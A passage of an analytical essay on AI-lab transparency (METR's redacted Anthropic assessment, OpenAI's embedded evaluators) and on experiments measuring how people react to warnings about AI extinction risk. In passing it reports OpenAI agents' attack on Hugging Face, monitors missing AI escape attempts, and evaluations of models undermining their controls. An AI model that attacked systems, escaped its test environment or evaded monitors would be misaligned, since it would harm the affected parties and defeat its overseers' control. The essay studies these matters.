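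The letter's signers accepted that staff should use an adequate confidential process, if one existed, before publishing. Their last request was for cases where that process failed, and an employee in California who publishes in those cases is still taking a risk. A pretraining researcher who thinks the regulator has ignored her can resign and describe her fears, as Coxon did, but she is least free to show the documents that would satisfy Coxon's critics.

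### What Anthropic let METR publish

An outside evaluator can look at confidential evidence and tell the public what it means. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had staff at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of the models but no payment.

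METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, the self-improvement that insiders fear may have begun, but doubling the pace is still far from making progress too fast for any human to follow.

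Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

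Anthropic's August risk report shows why an outside reader is useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

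The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. Adding "though it may be" would hardly have helped a rival. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. Investors have a right to such a document, and the rest of the public could read it too, but they would have had to think of looking in a share prospectus.

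METR (2026) had already concluded in May that the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was small and badly suited to measuring overall risk. Heavy redaction can sometimes be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that no hidden information was important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. However, that study was about the risk of agents escaping control, and a rival can probably learn less from that than from data on how to do research faster.

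### OpenAI's assessors

In September Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead announced agreements with four organisations, each with an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged this pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

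Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the systems that control them. The team will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

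If an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It can look for the gap in the logs, if it has access to them, or report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what it was about or how serious it was.

The other assessments differ in length and purpose. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks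 it falls short of Altman's pledge.

By December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers had warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Anthropic has compared the METR staff it hosts with the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while AI evaluators work on terms the company agreed to.

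### What needs to stay secret

Some secrecy protects the public. A report explaining how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker use the same method before other labs had fixed the same flaw. California's legislature sealed incident reports for a similar reason, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. People who fear an AI race should also share Anthropic's worry about accelerating its rivals, and Bostrom would call such details an information hazard. But the same redaction protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot separate its motives.

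Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for danger, since a company that must publish every alarming result may run fewer tests. METR concedes this in a proposal summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. It suggests tiered disclosure, with some information going to government, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Rules could also require the tests, so that companies could not avoid bad results by not testing.

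None of these reasons justifies hiding how dangerous a company thinks its systems are. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security, but argues that labs should still disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for deciding whether to scale up. A chemical company can tell its neighbours that a tank holds a toxic gas without publishing how the gas is made. A developer could likewise disclose that it has an unreleased model that can break into most corporate networks, that its monitors missed two escape attempts this month, and how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is. These disclosures would not teach a rival how to train the model.

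Outsiders cannot check a bare statement of risk, so a company could understate the danger to avoid regulation or overstate it to impress investors. METR's report on Anthropic partly addresses this problem, because METR had no payment at stake, saw the hidden evidence and published its own conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the full report. Legislators could then judge the evidence without publishing it online, although voters would still have to trust them to say honestly how bad it was.

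## What happens when people are told: the experiments

A warning about AI can change what a person believes, how accurate her belief is, how she feels and what she does. Suppose Marta, the school secretary, reads an article about AI causing human extinction. She might raise her estimate of the risk without learning anything true about it, or sleep badly for a week without ever calling her senator. Since late 2022, researchers and campaigners have been showing people such warnings and recording what happens. Most have measured belief, which takes only a question or two.

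### A few minutes of reading

The Existential Risk Observatory ran one of the first tests in December 2022, when hardly any of its respondents named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults, each of which saw one news article or video. These included a 500-word Vox piece arguing for concern, articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears. Participants listed three likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing the item. On average, 40% added AI to the list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

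The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the researchers wanted, which would have been easy after watching a video about AI ending the human race. It is therefore surprising that 60% did not move AI up their lists. The Observatory did not investigate how long the change lasted. It cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and if that happened here, the mean estimate would have settled at about 17%.

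The study also bears slightly on the fear that warnings will start an arms race. Participants became more aware of the danger, but the share who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not rise. However, the participants were members of the public, and the people who worried about a race were mostly thinking of governments.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven news items. An Economist item raised awareness in 52% of the people who saw it, and two Fox News items in about 30%. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, since fewer participants trusted Fox. But only 50 people saw each item, so the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 19 points, and comparing the best and worst of seven items exaggerates the difference. Trust in the outlet also cannot explain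 why two *Time* articles had such different effects. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised readers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, and one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about four. Yudkowsky's bluntness may have helped, or his 50 readers may have been easier to persuade.

A weaker design can produce a more impressive result. Noah Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk and asked how the reading had affected them, and 79% said they were more concerned. The study had no control group, and it relied on participants to judge how their own views had changed, which people do badly. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family.

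Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, fixed the main problem by adding a control group. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most. It cut the share who called the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's level, and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%.

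Because participants were randomly assigned, the articles probably caused these differences. But each tone had only one article, so the frightening one may have worked better for a reason other than its tone. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to read what they were given, whereas someone scrolling through X can skip a warning after three words. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is about economic policy, but it suggests how much this matters. In this field experiment of 3,160 people, some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion whenever the subject came up. The chatbot had little effect, and the paper argues that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday life. News articles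 about AI risk may likewise have less effect in everyday life than in experiments.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more demanding warning might do more. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people whose two surveys they could match, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

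The median's rise from 50% to 70% overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from ranges such as 40–60%, and the two figures are the midpoints of the ranges in which the median fell, so a few people moving from one range to the next can shift it by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The rise from 93% to 96% amounts to about two people, although the share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

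| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed the most. After about an hour on the subject, they also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The fall among self-described experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

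People who chose to come may have been easier to persuade than most, and only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject before. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second one, and if some of them left because they disliked the talk, the results overstate how persuasive it was. There was no control group, and although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker they had just applauded. The audience also heard only one side, and a talk by Yann LeCun might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

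### Persuaded or better informed?

Researchers cannot check whether these estimates are right, but they can compare them with expert opinion. The comparison raises doubts about whether the warnings educate people, because both groups ended further from the experts' figures than they started. The Harvard audience's median started at 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and then rose. In the Observatory's first study, participants started slightly below the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% and ended about four points above it.

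This doesn't show that the participants became less accurate. The questions were different, since the Harvard participants had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the researchers may have underestimated the risk. But neither study gives any reason to think that people ended up closer to the truth. A better test would ask readers what the typical expert estimate is and how widely experts disagree. Both questions have correct answers, and a warning that left people further from them would be bad even if it persuaded everybody.

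People might also reach a more considered view if they heard both sides. Kestin had said that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and he and Soares suggest that such points may have carried more weight with the experts. They could not check this because no audience heard Soares without the counterarguments. Johanna's mixed article did not test the effect of hearing both sides either, because it combined danger with hope and did not argue that the danger was small. A researcher would have to assign some people to hear Soares, some to hear a sceptic and some to hear both, which none of these studies did.

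### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Seth Lazar and other critics feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI is already doing. There is better evidence about this feared harm than about the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about AI as a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

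Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's rating of its capacity to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. In the third experiment, which allowed the fullest comparison, people rated bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than an existential disaster, whichever headlines they had seen.

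One result fits the critics' fear. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Their paper's title is therefore a little too confident, but any distraction among readers is probably small.

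Critics also worried about distracting legislators, journalists and funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A reader can rate both dangers as very serious, but a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. The study's participants also saw only five headlines, far less than the coverage of September 2026.

### Fear, panic and paralysis

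There is far less evidence about emotion. Johanna asked people how they felt straight after reading, mainly to check that the frightening article had frightened them. It had, and fear seemed to be the main reason the article changed their assessment of the risk. That falls far short of panic, and Johanna did not report whether anybody was still afraid a week later.

The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* suggests that imagined scenarios, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen people's fear of an AI catastrophe. This is plausible, particularly for people who find uncertainty hard to bear, but a literature review cannot show how many people a given warning would make ill.

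Even a good experiment could easily miss the worst reactions, because they are rare. If researchers exposed 1,000 people to a warning, followed them all for a year and saw no serious breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

which is the usual upper limit when a study of that size finds no cases. In an audience of 50 million, 0.3% would be 150,000 people. Violence is rarer still, and no survey experiment of any practical size could measure it. Doctors and crisis lines would be better placed to notice a surge in distress after something like Coxon's post.

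The Oxford experiment gives some evidence against paralysis, in which people become too frightened or hopeless to do anything, at least in the first few minutes. People who read either the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would look up the risks or talk to somebody about them in the next six months. Strong feelings of either kind were associated with a greater intention to engage. But nobody checked whether people did what they said they would, and helplessness might set in later, after they have looked up the risks and found nothing they can do.

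People may also differ in how they respond. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent global dangers, including AI, or ignore them. Someone who thinks the end is God's plan might respond differently to Hubinger's 10% than someone who thinks people would be to blame. But the study links existing beliefs to attitudes, so it does not show how a warning would affect either group.

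### A real incident works better than a famous name

The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative and liberal focus groups in two rounds, in late July and August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see which sentences they liked. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

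Before the second round, the full extent of the Hugging Face attack became public, so the firm replaced the three executives with an account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They compared it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed real.

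This supports the idea that the summer's events prepared the audience for Coxon. It also suggests how a warning could persuade people who distrust AI executives, since they can accept that the attack happened without trusting Sam Altman. But these were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and the second script differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed of themselves. The firm also found the kind of script it was looking for, one that would win support for safety rules.

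Participants backed the six policies in the first script whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but accepted specific measures, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey them or that officials would enforce them competently. If this is true of voters in general, campaigners can win support for most safety laws without convincing people that extinction is likely.

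People may need to feel afraid to support a pause in AI development. In the Oxford experiment, all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. People were more supportive of the agency if they thought regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause depended more on fear. The frightening article raised it most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less supportive of a pause.

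Engagious also tested an optimistic script, with promises of better health, more food and a stronger economy. Participants did not believe many of the claims. This is some evidence that they could hear the other side and stay worried, but the firm describes the script as full of weak arguments. A stronger script, perhaps from a researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely, would have been a fairer test.

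### Jobs, children and the bottom of the list

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages and asking which was the most and which the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall.

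The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they want a public movement to push for AI rules. They write that warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, so the result goes against their own experience. But it supports the strategy they recommend, starting with harms that people already recognise.

They say in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but their results are less uniform. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could make a large difference. One message, about an AI therapist that left somebody unsure what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's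 messages as the best about as often as the worst. A better-written message about extinction might have done better too.

The survey asked which messages would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but nobody had to act, so "mobilise" is a strong word for what it measured. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it would move to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but seldom saw it as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

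A British trial came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, asked for funding in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to test different messages in experiments. The trial that followed in March 2026, described in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of several harms from AI, then used an index to measure their willingness to act.

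| Theme | American message test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children | Near the top | Not tested |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Last | 14 |

The best theme scores exactly 100, so the index probably shows how the themes compare rather than what percentage of people would act. Extinction did worst in both countries, so that result is less likely to be an accident of wording. Jobs came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain. The American test did not include the environment, so which theme comes first depends partly on which others are tested. Both tests took place before the Hugging Face attack, and if Engagious is right about the effect of a real incident, extinction might do better now.

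By the end of the British trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, the most concrete action in any of these studies. But the essay gives only a total for the petition, so the figure is not evidence that people who read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest until then, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes a minute and a protest takes most of a day. The people in Pennsylvania also had a local project they could stop, and did, while Londoners worried about superintelligence have no comparable local project to oppose.

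### Changing your mind and keeping the app

People can accept a warning about AI and want the government to act without changing their own behaviour. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment in which 482 people were told that unrestricted AI tools might erode children's quantitative skills, and 511 others were not. At the start, both groups thought that AI helped with these skills. Afterwards, the informed group believed on average that it did long-term damage, and their beliefs differed from the control group's by 0.43 standard deviations. The information did not change their demand for AI tools, but it increased their support for collective restrictions.

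A parent may have good reason to do this. If the other children in the class get better marks by using an AI tutor, her child will fall behind without one, even if all of them would learn more arithmetic if none of them used AI. She is like a lab that wants everyone to slow down but won't slow down alone. The danger in this experiment was poor arithmetic, and people may respond differently to the risk of extinction. Still, after reading Coxon's post, Marta could keep using a chatbot for her letters to parents and also vote for a senator who would stop its makers from building superintelligence. A company would be wrong to take her subscription as a sign that she wasn't worried.
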